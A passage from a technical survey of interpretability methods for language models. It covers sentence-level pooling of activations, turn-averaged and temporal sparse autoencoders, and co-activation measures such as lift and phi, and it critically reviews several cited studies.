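The last-token rule assumes that a model gathers information about a sentence at its end. The first evidence for this in language models of the current type came from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes (simple regressions on activations) to predict the publication date of New York Times headlines. For Llama-2-70b, probing a full stop added after the headline gave notably better predictions than probing the headline's own last token. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so this result shows only what information is present at the full stop.

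Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tested whether Pythia-2.8b uses sentiment information stored at commas. They gave it short stories in which, for instance, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The model had to predict whether John feels excited or nervous. The team used activation patching, replacing some activations with those from a story with the opposite preferences while holding the attention weights fixed. Patching the phrases but not the commas after them reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%. Patching only the commas reduced it by 37%, and patching both by 75%. So about half of the effect passed through the commas, which have no sentiment of their own.

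The relative effect of patching the full stops also grew with distance. When the story continued straight after the preference, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens in between, the ratio was 1.15. On real film reviews that each contained a comma, removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it at the commas alone lowered it to 82%. These are good causal tests, but they concern one property that a single direction can capture, and a record of who hates what would be more complicated.

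In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) later tested how much of the preceding text can be recovered from the activations at a single token, by training a copy of each model to reconstruct it. Punctuation and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions and nouns among the worst, across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Since "the" often appears in the middle of a sentence, this looks more like a general tendency for tokens with little content of their own to carry context than like a summary at the end of the sentence. Deleting punctuation from the input also lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on a long-context test from 0.388 to 0.359. This is weaker evidence, because text without punctuation is harder to parse and unlike most of the model's training data.

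In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter reconstruction test on seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the activation at its full stop, and counted only exact matches. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, even though any of the nouns could be subject or object. Its accuracy was typically over 85% for lists of three to five words and over 50% for sentences with more varied grammar.

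The perfect score is less impressive because 80 nouns and 16 verbs allow only about 100,000 sentences of that form. The decoder was also perfect on activations from the first layer, where the model has had just one round of attention. One round is enough to copy the words to the full stop but leaves little room to interpret them. For the varied sentences, McCoy and colleagues found that the activations at the full stop mainly reflected the linear order of the words, not their grammatical structure. They also note that their new decoder recovered the sentences, not the language model itself.

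Language models seem to differ in how much they depend on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on small logic problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" To test whether punctuation was necessary, they set the activations at full stops and question marks to zero, one layer at a time. To test whether it was sufficient, they set all the other activations to zero instead. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of a DeepSeek model's 24, and none of Gemma's.

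Even the GPT-2 result needs some care. The question mark is also the last token in these prompts, where the model has to produce its answer, so the late layers should be expected to depend on it. A more informative test changed only the first full stop, replacing its activation after "Dave is nice" with the one from after "Ben is purple", and then asked "Is Ben purple?" In the DeepSeek model, the share of answers that matched the new sentence rose from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then fell back. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, and Gemma's answers hardly changed. An analyst who reads the full stop at the wrong layer, or in the wrong model, could miss most of the information the model got from the sentence.

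Information can also gather at tokens that aren't punctuation marks. In logic prompts, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that influence on the answer was concentrated on the tokens that close or anchor each block, such as the truth value that completes a fact, in all four models it tested. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) looked at the geometry of activations around sentence boundaries. Their local dimensionality, roughly the number of independent ways in which nearby activations vary, was highest at the last word of the sentence, and the largest change from one token to the next came just after the boundary. These results fit the idea that something accumulates towards the end of a sentence, but they don't show what it is.

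In a longer text, the activations at a full stop may not describe its sentence alone, because attention also gives the full stop access to all the earlier sentences. To find out what comes from the current sentence, the analyst would have to keep that sentence fixed and change the text before it.

### Training an autoencoder on averages

Most sparse autoencoders learn from single tokens, and pooling comes afterwards. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reversed the order. Their span is a turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant in a conversation. If T is the set of tokens in the turn and xₜ is the activation vector at token t, the training input is the average

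x̄ = (1/|T|) Σₜ xₜ

and the autoencoder minimises

‖x̄ − dec(enc(x̄))‖²

Here enc is the encoder and dec is the decoder. The encoder multiplies the vector by a matrix and keeps only the largest results across a batch of examples, so that an average of 128 features are active per example. This replaces the penalty on activity in the standard objective. The average of the token activations has the same size as a single activation, so existing architectures and training code work unchanged.

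The idea behind the method is that much of a token's activation concerns that particular word and what comes next. These parts vary from token to token and tend to average out, while topic, tone and similar properties persist. In the five-token example, averaging reduces A's 9 to 1.8 but leaves B's 2 unchanged. The autoencoder then learns features from what remains.

Der and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model whose activation vectors have 3,584 numbers. The text came from a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. The main comparisons used assistant turns at layer 19, about 70% of the way through the model. The data contained about 1.58 million turns and 266 million tokens, or roughly 168 tokens per turn.

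Another goal was a dictionary that describes both the turn and its individual tokens. One design, the decoupled model, trains two autoencoders that share nothing, one on the turn's average activation, x̄, and the other on what is left at each token, xₜ − x̄. If a researcher changes a turn-level feature by shifting every token's activation by the same amount, the average changes but the remainders don't, so the second autoencoder can't detect the change.

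The nested model avoids this with a single autoencoder whose features form an inner and an outer group. Its loss is

Σₜ ‖xₜ − dec(enc(xₜ))‖² + α ‖x̄ − dec_inner(enc_inner(x̄))‖²

The first term trains all the features together to rebuild each token. The second trains the inner features alone to rebuild the average, which pushes them towards representing properties of the whole turn. The team tried values of α from 0.25 to 4 and settled on 1, with 16,384 features in each group.

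The next table gives the reconstruction errors on unseen turns. The error is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, divided by the average squared length of the original. An autoencoder that always returned a vector of zeros would have an error of 1.

| Autoencoder | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
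| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The per-token autoencoder's error is more than twice as high on averages as on the tokens it was trained on, so an analyst who has only a ready-made dictionary should encode each token first and pool the features afterwards. The turn-averaged autoencoder does even worse on single tokens. Its error of 1.799 is higher than a vector of zeros would give, so its features can't show where in the turn a property comes from. The nested model loses little accuracy on either averages or tokens. The turn-averaged autoencoder's lower error (0.097, against 0.162 for the per-token one) doesn't mean it is better, since averages may be easier to reconstruct than individual tokens.

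### Recognising a text and describing it

Low error doesn't guarantee useful features, so the team compared what the features reveal about a turn. Claude labeled each feature based on the 25 texts that activated it most. One test turn read, "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95." The right answer is 88. The active turn-averaged features included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". The nested model's features also reflected the mistake. The per-token features, summed over the turn, covered digits and numerical reasoning but not the mistake.

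This example is attractive because no single word in it means "wrong". But the paper lists the sentence among the strongest examples for one of the two error features, so the label may partly describe the case it is supposed to explain. The feature might also respond to a type of puzzle that chatbots usually get wrong, whether or not this answer is wrong. Changing 95 to 88 would help separate these explanations. If the feature stays equally active, it isn't detecting the error.

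In a broader test on 2,000 unseen turns, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the lists of feature labels. In the first task, the judge saw one list and ten texts and had to pick the text the list came from, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The judge picked correctly 95.0% of the time with per-token features pooled by maximum, 87.0% with per-token features pooled by sum, and 73.9% with turn-averaged features.

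The second task reversed the ranking. Claude first summarised each turn in 24 fields, such as topic, tone, certainty and intended audience. The judge then saw two feature lists and chose the one that covered the summary more completely. Turn-averaged features won 87.9% of their comparisons overall, and 79.7% of those against per-token features pooled by maximum. The overall figure is raised by comparisons with the nested features pooled by maximum, which won only 3.4% of their own comparisons.

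Both results make sense. The nine wrong texts in the first task were chosen at random, so one rare word was often enough to identify the right one, and the maximum preserves rare words. The 24 fields mostly cover general properties, and Claude had instructions not to quote or paraphrase the text. A summary that listed names, places and events might have favoured the per-token features.

The coverage result also depends on the judge. In a separate check, turn-averaged features won between 62.7% and 83.1% of comparisons under three configurations of two Claude models. Under a fourth, in which the researchers supplied the start of the judge's answer, these features won 49.1%, no better than chance. The team concluded that this fourth judge was unreliable. A measure that used no judge, only the similarity between labels and summary fields, also put turn-averaged features first, but by a small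 margin. They scored 0.663, against 0.658 for nested features pooled by sum and 0.617 for per-token features pooled by maximum. This measure still relied on labels and summaries written by a language model.

Der and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on language models at every stage and that their labelling prompts differed between the types of autoencoder. They chose their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast, and all the results come from one model with 7 billion parameters. The turn-averaged features again covered more of the main topics in two documents of about 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, but the team picked these two from around 50. One of the topics they credited in a paper about rendering grass was "Video game mechanics, tips, and lore explanations".

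### Choosing a rule for sentences

The maximum activation over tokens is the natural choice for detecting whether a sentence mentions something specific, such as a dog or a legal term, because one strong activation is enough. The mean or sum suits tone and topic better, and the mean is safer when sentences differ in length. The activation at the last token or the full stop suits questions about what information is available to the model at the end of a sentence, provided the analyst has checked the layer and the model. For questions about who did what to whom, it is better to keep each token's values separate and postpone pooling.

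Turn-averaged features look most useful for long messages. The paper also uses them to draw attribution graphs with one set of nodes per turn. It describes the method as applicable to spans of any length, but tests it on turns and whole documents and doesn't train on sentences. The arithmetic example is a one-sentence turn, which is encouraging but hardly tests how well the method works on sentences.

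Sentences could be harder because they are short. If the word-specific part of the activation varied independently from token to token, its typical size in the average would shrink with the square root of the number of tokens. It would fall to about 8% of its original size over 168 tokens, but only to about 32% over 10. These figures are a rough guide because real tokens aren't independent, but they suggest that a dictionary trained on sentence averages would contain more features for particular words than one trained on turns. Reusing the turn-level dictionary might not work well either. At layer 21, a dictionary trained only on assistant turns had an error of 0.088 on assistant turns but 0.272 on user turns.

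Researchers have trained autoencoders on other kinds of sentence vector. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used sentence embeddings, which come from models built to turn a text into one vector, and found features for topics such as storm damage and critics' reviews of music. Zhang and McCoy used both embeddings and the final-layer activation at the full stop. They checked the features against known pairs of a word and a grammatical position, such as "actor" as subject. Features from a standard autoencoder matched these pairs less well than those from one that was given the pairs during training, as one would expect. The same check would be a good first test for sentence averages, because it would show whether averaging preserves a word's grammatical position or only the word itself.

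## Training features that follow context from token to token

Der and colleagues averaged activations over a whole turn before training, which loses the order of the tokens. In November 2025, two groups instead kept the activation at every token and changed the training objective to connect each token with earlier ones. Both hoped to separate content that lasts across a text from content that belongs to a single word.

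### What the standard objective assumes

For a text of T tokens, a standard sparse autoencoder minimises

Σₜ ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λ Σₜ R(zₜ)

This loss sums the usual reconstruction error and penalty over the tokens. Dzₜ is the reconstruction of the activation xₜ from the dictionary D and the feature values zₜ, and R is the penalty, for instance the sum of the feature values. Each term involves only one token.

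Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, work out what this objective assumes about text. They treat training as a search for the most probable feature values given the activations. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the likelihood (how probable the activations are given the feature values) times the prior (how probable the feature values are before anyone looks at the activations). Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum with the same form as the objective. The reconstruction error corresponds to the likelihood and the penalty to the prior. Undoing the logarithm for the penalty gives

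P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ Σₜ R(zₜ)) = Πₜ exp(−λR(zₜ))

The prior is a product with one factor per token, so it assumes independence across tokens. Every factor has the same form, so the prior is the same at every position.

Suppose one feature has the value 1 at all four tokens of a short text, while in another four-token text, four unrelated features each have the value 1 at a different token. The penalty is 4λ in both cases. A text that stays on one subject is surely more common than one that changes subject at every word, but the objective treats the two patterns as equally likely.

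The argument also applies to autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features at each token, which implies that the first token of a document involves as many concepts as the five-hundredth. The BatchTopK variant fixes only the average number of active features across a batch, so one token can use more features if another uses fewer.

An encoder that processes tokens separately can still find similar features at neighbouring tokens, because the language model's attention has already mixed context into each activation. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested two kinds of autoencoder whose objectives don't relate tokens to one another. After a feature had been active, later activations still contained a signal along its direction, even at tokens where the feature was inactive. Standard features can therefore contain information about context, although nothing in their training specifically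 rewards it.

### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues then checked the assumption against activations from two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first estimated how many directions the activations occupy at each position. For each position, they averaged the squared cosine similarity between activations from pairs of texts. The estimated dimensionality is 1 divided by this average, so an average of 0.05 would give 20 dimensions. The estimate rose steadily with position, but it stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the tokens within each text.

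They also measured how much of each activation lies in the space spanned by the activations before it. A context of 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random 500-dimensional subspace would account for about 22% if the activations had no preferred direction. The calculation also chooses the best combination of earlier activations after seeing the current one, so it measures overlap with the context, which is easier to achieve than prediction. A 20-token sentence has far fewer earlier activations to combine.

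The paper proves that allowing an autoencoder too few active features can break up smooth structure. Suppose the activations near some point can vary in three independent ways, but the autoencoder can use only two features at a time. Two features can produce only a flat sheet, so to reconstruct the whole neighbourhood accurately, the autoencoder has to use different pairs of features for nearly identical activations. An analyst would then see a feature switch off between two tokens even though the activations had barely changed.

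It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The proof concerns variation around a single point, but the measured dimensionality counts directions across many texts, so it can grow while the variation around each point stays within the autoencoder's budget.

### Splitting an activation into predictable and novel parts

Lubana and colleagues' alternative is Temporal Feature Analysis. It divides each activation into a predictable part, which resembles earlier tokens, and a novel part, which is new at this token:

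xₜ ≈ Dz_p,t + Dz_n,t

The method calculates the predictable part first. It encodes every activation with a linear map and a ReLU. An attention step then compares the current token's encoding with those of earlier tokens, turns the comparisons into weights, and combines the earlier encodings into z_p,t. Next, the method subtracts Dz_p,t from xₜ and passes the remainder through an ordinary sparse encoder, which keeps only the largest values. The result is z_n,t. Training minimises

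(1/T) Σₜ [‖xₜ − D(z_p,t + z_n,t)‖² + λR(z_n,t)]

The penalty applies only to the novel part, so the predictable part can represent a topic that persists for a paragraph without being penalized.

Suppose the dictionary contains two directions at right angles. The activations at two earlier tokens are (4, 0) and (4, 2), and attention gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the predictable part is (4, 0.5). If the current activation is (4, 3), the remainder is (0, 2.5), and one novel feature with a value of 2.5 completes the reconstruction. A standard autoencoder with the same dictionary would need two features, with values of 4 and 3, so its penalty would be 7λ instead of 2.5λ.

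The word "predictable" is slightly misleading, because the weight given to each earlier token depends partly on the current activation. The method still assumes independence, but only for the novel parts, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong too. For instance, an unexpected name in a story often comes with several other unexpected words.

The method was trained on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Its reconstruction error was about the same as that of a BatchTopK autoencoder: 0.139 for both on web text, and 0.139 against 0.152 on stories. But the two weren't compared at equal sparsity, because the predictable part can use any number of dictionary entries. In the reported examples it used about 2,000, though these varied together along only 20 to 30 independent directions. The novel part used about 400 directions. The predictable part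 therefore gives an analyst a few broad patterns, while the novel part gives a short list of features to label in the usual way.

The predictable part made up 74–80% of the reconstruction by size, but on its own it explained only 11–17% of the variance, while the novel part explained 64–66%. A component that mostly reproduced the average activation at every token would also be large and explain little variance, so the predictable part's size is weak evidence of how much context it contains.

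### Slow signals and story events

Lubana and colleagues tested whether the two parts capture different kinds of information. They split the activations of short stories into slow and fast components with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. They set the boundary so that each component had about half of the signal. They then used CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the similarities between tokens in one representation match those in another.

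| Representation | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ReLU autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The separation is clear, but some of it follows from the method's design, because the predictable part combines earlier tokens and averaging smooths almost any signal. A running average of ordinary autoencoder features would be a useful comparison, since it might also score well on the slow component.

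The boundary between slow and fast changes was a tenth of the Nyquist frequency, or one cycle every 20 tokens for data with one value per token. By this standard, most of what changes within a short sentence is fast, including who is acting on whom.

In a second test, GPT-5 wrote 50 stories, most under 150 tokens, with sudden changes of event, and labelled where each event began. The researchers checked the labels informally. They subtracted the average code from each token's code to remove anything shared across the story, then compared tokens from the same event and tokens from different events. In the predictable part, tokens from the same event were much more similar. The novel part and the standard autoencoders showed little similarity in either case. Clustering a story's tokens by standard features tended to group repeated words such as "and", while clustering them by the predictable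 part gave groups that roughly matched the events.

Here, too, smoothing could explain some of the result. Two tokens from the same event are usually closer together than two from different events, so any code that changes gradually will have an advantage. A fairer comparison would use pairs the same distance apart, such as ten positions, with some pairs inside a single event and others on either side of a boundary.

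### Garden-path sentences

The third test, which is closer to sentence structure, uses 50 garden-path sentences and a matched control for each, all written by GPT-5. For example, the control for "The old man the boat" is "The sailors man the boat". Lubana and colleagues divided each sentence into a subject phrase ("The old"), a verb ("man") and an object phrase ("the boat"). They averaged the codes within each part and calculated the cosine similarity between the averages.

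In a code that reflects the ambiguity, they expected the verb to be about as similar to the subject phrase in the garden-path sentences as in the controls, and more similar to the object phrase than to the subject phrase. Similarities in the predictable part barely changed with the type of sentence, whereas those in the novel part and the standard autoencoders varied a great deal. A clustering algorithm grouped words according to the correct reading when applied to the predictable part, but according to the misleading reading when applied to standard features.

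The evidence doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that Temporal Feature Analysis correctly parses garden-path sentences. The code at "man" can't contain the resolved reading, because it can't depend on later words. If "man" is grouped with "the boat", this must be due to the codes at the later words, whose predictable parts draw on earlier tokens, including "man". The first two words of such a short sentence also have almost no context, which could be enough to separate them from the rest.

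The controls don't rule this out, because "man" is also a verb in "The sailors man the boat". A code that always grouped the third word with the words after it would pass the test. A better control would be "The old man sat down", in which "man" belongs with "the old". If the predictable part still grouped "man" with "sat down", it would be responding to position rather than grammar. Lubana and colleagues mention subtracting the average code for the stories, but they don't mention doing so for these sentences. Without that step, a large constant component could keep the similarities stable regardless of the sentence's content.

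Only one of their experiments changed what the model did. They placed nine words on a 3-by-3 grid and gave the model a 500-token random walk, in which each word is a neighbour of the previous one. With enough context, the model starts to predict neighbouring words. The researchers then replaced the final token's representation with one for a different word on the grid. When they did this using the predictable part, the model's predictions shifted to the new word's neighbours for four of the nine words. The main text reports no success with any other code, though according to the appendix, two of those four words also responded to changes in the novel part. This is some evidence that the model uses the context in the predictable part, but a walk on a grid has no grammar, so the experiment did not test whether the model uses it for grammatical relationships.

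During training, the two parts compete to explain the activation, and in many runs on Llama the novel part suddenly became dominant. Switching to BatchTopK for the novel part fixed this. At a layer about 81% of the way through Llama, the predictable part never became dominant. Lubana and colleagues suggest that deep layers discard context the model doesn't need to predict the next token. If so, standard autoencoders may be good enough for those layers.

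### Temporal Sparse Autoencoders

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, made a smaller change. Their encoder still processes each token separately, and only the loss connects neighbouring tokens. They assume that a speaker's words depend on high-level information, such as subject and intent, and on low-level information, such as a word's grammatical gender. The high-level information should stay nearly constant within a text. In "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", they would expect a plant biology feature to be active throughout and a plural noun feature only at "plants".

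The first 20% of about 16,000 features are reserved for high-level information, and the rest are for low-level information. One term in the loss measures how well the high-level features rebuild the activation on their own, and another measures how well all the features rebuild it together. The low-level features therefore learn whatever the high-level ones leave out. This part of the design comes from an existing method, the Matryoshka autoencoder.

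The new part is a contrastive loss. Each training batch contains N pairs of adjacent tokens, shuffled so that the batch covers varied texts. Let s(i, j) be the cosine similarity between the high-level features at the current token of pair i and those at the previous token of pair j. The loss for pair i is

−ln [exp(s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j))]

Training averages this loss over the batch and adds a second version that starts from the previous token instead. Suppose there are two pairs, and a token's similarity is 0.9 with its own predecessor and 0.1 with the predecessor in the other pair. The loss for that token is ln(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.37. If the high-level features had the same values in every text, all the similarities would be 1 and the loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. To reduce the loss, the features have to be stable within a text and different between texts.

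Most other texts in a batch won't be about animals, so an animal feature is enough to distinguish "The dog chased the cat" from nearly all of them. The contrastive loss therefore barely rewards high-level features for encoding which animal did the chasing.

### Smoother features at little cost

Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-160m and Gemma2-2b, with an average of 20 active features per token. The next table compares them with a Matryoshka autoencoder, which has the same two groups of features but no contrastive loss, and with BatchTopK, which has a single group. The team measured roughness by dividing each active feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens by the size of the change in the activation, then averaging over features and texts. Lower values mean smoother features.

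| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Roughness, all features | High-level | Low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: temporal | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia: Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Pythia: BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.13 | – | – |
| Gemma: temporal | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma: Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Gemma: BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.13 | – | – |

The contrastive loss hardly affected reconstruction and did little to smooth the dictionary as a whole. It mainly sorted the features, putting smoother ones in the high-level group and rougher ones in the low-level group.

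This roughness measure depends on the scale of the features, so a feature could look smoother just because its values are smaller. The appendix includes other measures that avoid this problem by comparing fast with slow variation. On a wavelet-based measure, the high-level group scored 3.85 and the Matryoshka group scored 7.94. On a Fourier-based measure, the scores were 0.75 and 0.77. The high-level features were smoother on both, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the measure.

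Automatic labels were about as accurate as before, scoring 0.83 for all three autoencoders on Gemma and between 0.81 and 0.85 on Pythia. The temporal loss didn't reduce feature absorption either, with a measured fraction of 0.24, against 0.22 for the Matryoshka autoencoder. The paper says the temporal version had fewer split features, but its table lists 2.19 for the temporal version and 1.96 for the Matryoshka autoencoder.

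### Topic, text and grammar

To find out what the features represent, Bhalla and colleagues trained classifiers on the feature values at the last 20 tokens of multiple-choice exam questions. The classifiers predicted the question's subject, such as European history (semantics), which question a token came from (context), or the token's part of speech (syntax). Temporal features were clearly better than the two standard kinds for semantics and context, and about as good for syntax. The pattern also held on Wikipedia and a collection of web pages.

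The result for subjects is more informative because the contrastive loss has no labels that connect two different questions about European history. The loss does directly encourage tokens from the same text to have similar features, so these features unsurprisingly help to identify the text.

The team also varied the training on Pythia and repeated the classification with five features at a time. In one variant, they compared each token with a random earlier token, up to about 25 positions back, instead of its immediate predecessor. Accuracy rose by 0.11 for identifying the question, but fell by 0.10 for parts of speech and 0.02 for subjects. Giving half the dictionary to high-level features had a similar effect. Accuracy rose by 0.09 for questions and 0.02 for subjects, but fell by 0.08 for parts of speech. Researchers can therefore get features that follow a text over a longer range, but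 they may lose grammatical information, which could make the features less useful for studying who did what to whom.

The contrast with other texts also matters. When the team replaced the contrastive loss with a simple penalty on the difference between adjacent tokens, accuracy fell by 0.07 on subjects and by 0.10 on identifying the question.

In another demonstration, Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a maths question into one text. The most active temporal features changed near the joins and stayed fairly steady in between. Some features remained active in later, unrelated passages. The researchers suggest that the model itself retains earlier context. This is plausible, but this persistence means an active feature doesn't always describe the sentence in which it is active.

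Temporal features also worked better for steering. The team chose 30 features, increased each one while Gemma was writing, and had Llama 3.3 70B grade whether the output contained the concept and was coherent. The temporal features gave a better balance between concept and coherence. Very strong steering with a medical feature from the temporal autoencoder still produced a readable case report, while the comparable Matryoshka feature produced a string of repeated digits. This is causal evidence that the temporal features affect the subject of a text. However, the test favors temporal features because steering keeps a feature active over a long stretch, which their training encouraged.

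### Does the meaning of a sentence change slowly?

Both methods assume that meaning changes slowly and that grammar and word choice change quickly. That assumption is reasonable for topics. Bhalla and colleagues draw on a 2004 model by Griffiths and colleagues in which a document's topic influences words throughout the text, while syntax depends mostly on nearby words. But a sentence's meaning also includes what it claims about its topic, and one word can change that claim.

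"The medicine worked" and "The medicine never worked" have the same topic but make opposite claims. The reversal can also come late, as in "The medicine worked, the company falsely claimed." Up to "company", the reader has no reason to doubt that the medicine worked. A description of the whole sentence would need something that changes abruptly at "falsely".

The contrastive loss doesn't prevent such a change. In the example with two pairs, if the similarity between adjacent tokens drops from 0.9 to 0.4 at one word, the loss for that pair rises from 0.37 to about 0.55. Averaged over 20 tokens, the increase is less than 0.01. A high-level feature could therefore switch once per sentence while adding little to the loss. But the contrastive loss doesn't encourage the switch either, so training will produce it only if switching improves reconstruction enough. The information might instead be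 stored in a low-level feature, which an analyst looking for meaning would ignore.

In Temporal Feature Analysis, "falsely" would probably appear in the novel part first. The predictable parts at "claimed" and the full stop could then draw on it. This would preserve the information that something is false, but not necessarily which claim is false.

Neither group tested negation. A simple experiment would be to train two classifiers to predict whether an event happened, one on the high-level features and one on the low-level features, using many sentence pairs such as "The medicine worked" and "The medicine never worked". The test sentences should cover new subjects, so that the classifiers can't rely on topic. They should also include words like "falsely" and "failed to", so that a feature that only detects "never" isn't enough. For Temporal Feature Analysis, the same experiment could compare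 the predictable and novel parts at each token after the negation.

Der and colleagues raise a different objection, that conceptual features in standard autoencoders often activate at scattered positions and don't vary smoothly. A feature for sarcasm, for example, might be active at only three words in a paragraph. A loss that favours similar values at adjacent tokens could miss the feature or spread it over words where it doesn't belong. Averages over a turn don't depend on where in the turn the evidence occurs.

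The results in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* partly address this. If a signal remains in the activations after its feature has switched off, scattered activity may partly reflect the encoder's limit on how many features can be active. A sarcasm signal might be present throughout the paragraph but strong enough to activate its feature at only three words. The paper proposes learning a separate timescale for each feature, which seems more realistic than dividing them all into slow and fast. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge they tried only one division, and suggest separate levels for books, paragraphs, sentences and tokens. A sentence level would be most useful here, because the relevant information should persist until the full stop and may then have to change at once.

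### Later uses

*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the contrastive loss to neighbouring patches of video, and notes that the loss competes with reconstruction for the limited number of active features. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which trains autoencoders on chunks of text, uses Bhalla and colleagues' method as a token-level baseline.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used a temporal autoencoder to compare models trained on easy, medium or hard maths problems. The models learned by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward when their final answer was correct. The study trained the autoencoder on one fully trained model, then kept it fixed for the comparison. It looked for features that became more closely associated with reasoning words during training on one difficulty level but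 not the other two, and found 5 for easy problems, 4 for medium ones and 35 for hard ones.

Models with more reasoning features didn't necessarily reason better. Training on hard problems gave the worst results, and it often weakened existing reasoning features while strengthening features for surface details, such as the letters that label points in geometry. The study defines reasoning features through a fixed list of words, so some of the 35 may reflect a change in how the model writes rather than how it solves problems.

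The study then used the features to guide training. It split each answer into sentences, averaged the features over each sentence, and measured how far these averages had moved from those of a reference model. Tokens followed by larger movements had more influence on training. When every attempt at a problem received the same reward, the study replaced that reward with a score calculated from the features. This method averaged 38.40 on five maths benchmarks, compared with 36.67 for ordinary training on all the problems.

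This is one of the few studies that used sentence-level feature values to change a model and measured the result. However, the improvement came from only two of the five benchmarks. On one of those two, AIME 2024, the score rose from 10% to 16.67%, which is two more correct answers out of 30. The main comparison also has no run guided by an ordinary autoencoder, so it doesn't show whether training features on adjacent tokens made any difference.

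## Measuring which units are active in the same sentences

After pooling, an analyst has a table with one row per sentence and one column per unit. The simplest way to look for relationships between units is to count how often two of them are active in the same row. The results depend heavily on how the analyst defines a span, decides when a unit is active, scores pairs, and sorts them into groups.

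### Spans and thresholds

In "The dog chased the cat", a hypothetical dog feature is active at "dog" and a cat feature at "cat". Counting by token gives zero co-activations for this pair, and counting by sentence gives one. Counting by blocks of several hundred tokens would also pair the dog feature with a horse feature active ten sentences later. The co-activation studies in this section counted by token, by long block or within a single prompt, so their results may not hold for sentences.

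The threshold matters because many activations are too weak to mean much. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) counted a feature as active if its value was above 1. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used 1.5 for GPT-2 Small in a similar project in the summer of 2024. A feature for formal style that stayed at 1.2 for a whole sentence would count as active only at the lower threshold.

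Alternatively, each unit can have its own threshold, such as the value it exceeds in 5% of sentences. This removes differences in scale, but it also counts every unit as active equally often, even units that are rarely active. Gated neurons almost always have some nonzero value, so their results depend largely on the threshold. They also need separate thresholds for positive and negative values.

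### Scoring a pair

Suppose that unit A is active in 400 of 10,000 sentences, unit B in 500, and both in 100. If the two were independent, they would be active together in 4% × 5% = 0.2% of the sentences, or 20. With N for the total number of sentences, a and b for the number with each unit, and c for the number with both, three common measures are

lift = cN / (ab)

phi = (cN − ab) / √(a(N − a)b(N − b))

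Jaccard = c / (a + b − c)

Lift is the number of sentences in which both units are active divided by the number expected by chance, here 100/20 = 5. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes/no data, here about 0.19. Jaccard is the number of sentences in which both units are active divided by the number in which at least one is, here 100/800 = 0.125.

A fourth measure, mutual information, covers all four cases (both units active, only A, only B, neither). It is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over these cases, where p is the actual share of sentences and q is the share expected if the units were independent. For A and B, the total is 0.014 bits. There are 0.242 bits of uncertainty about whether A is active in a random sentence, so knowing whether B is active removes about 6% of it.

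The measures disagree most about very rare and very common units, as the following table shows for four pairs in 10,000 sentences.

| Pair | Lift | Phi | Jaccard | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, together in 100 sentences | 5 | 0.19 | 0.125 | 0.014 |
| Same frequencies as A and B, never together | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Two units active once each, in the same sentence | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0015 |
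| Two independent units, each in 9,000 sentences | 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |

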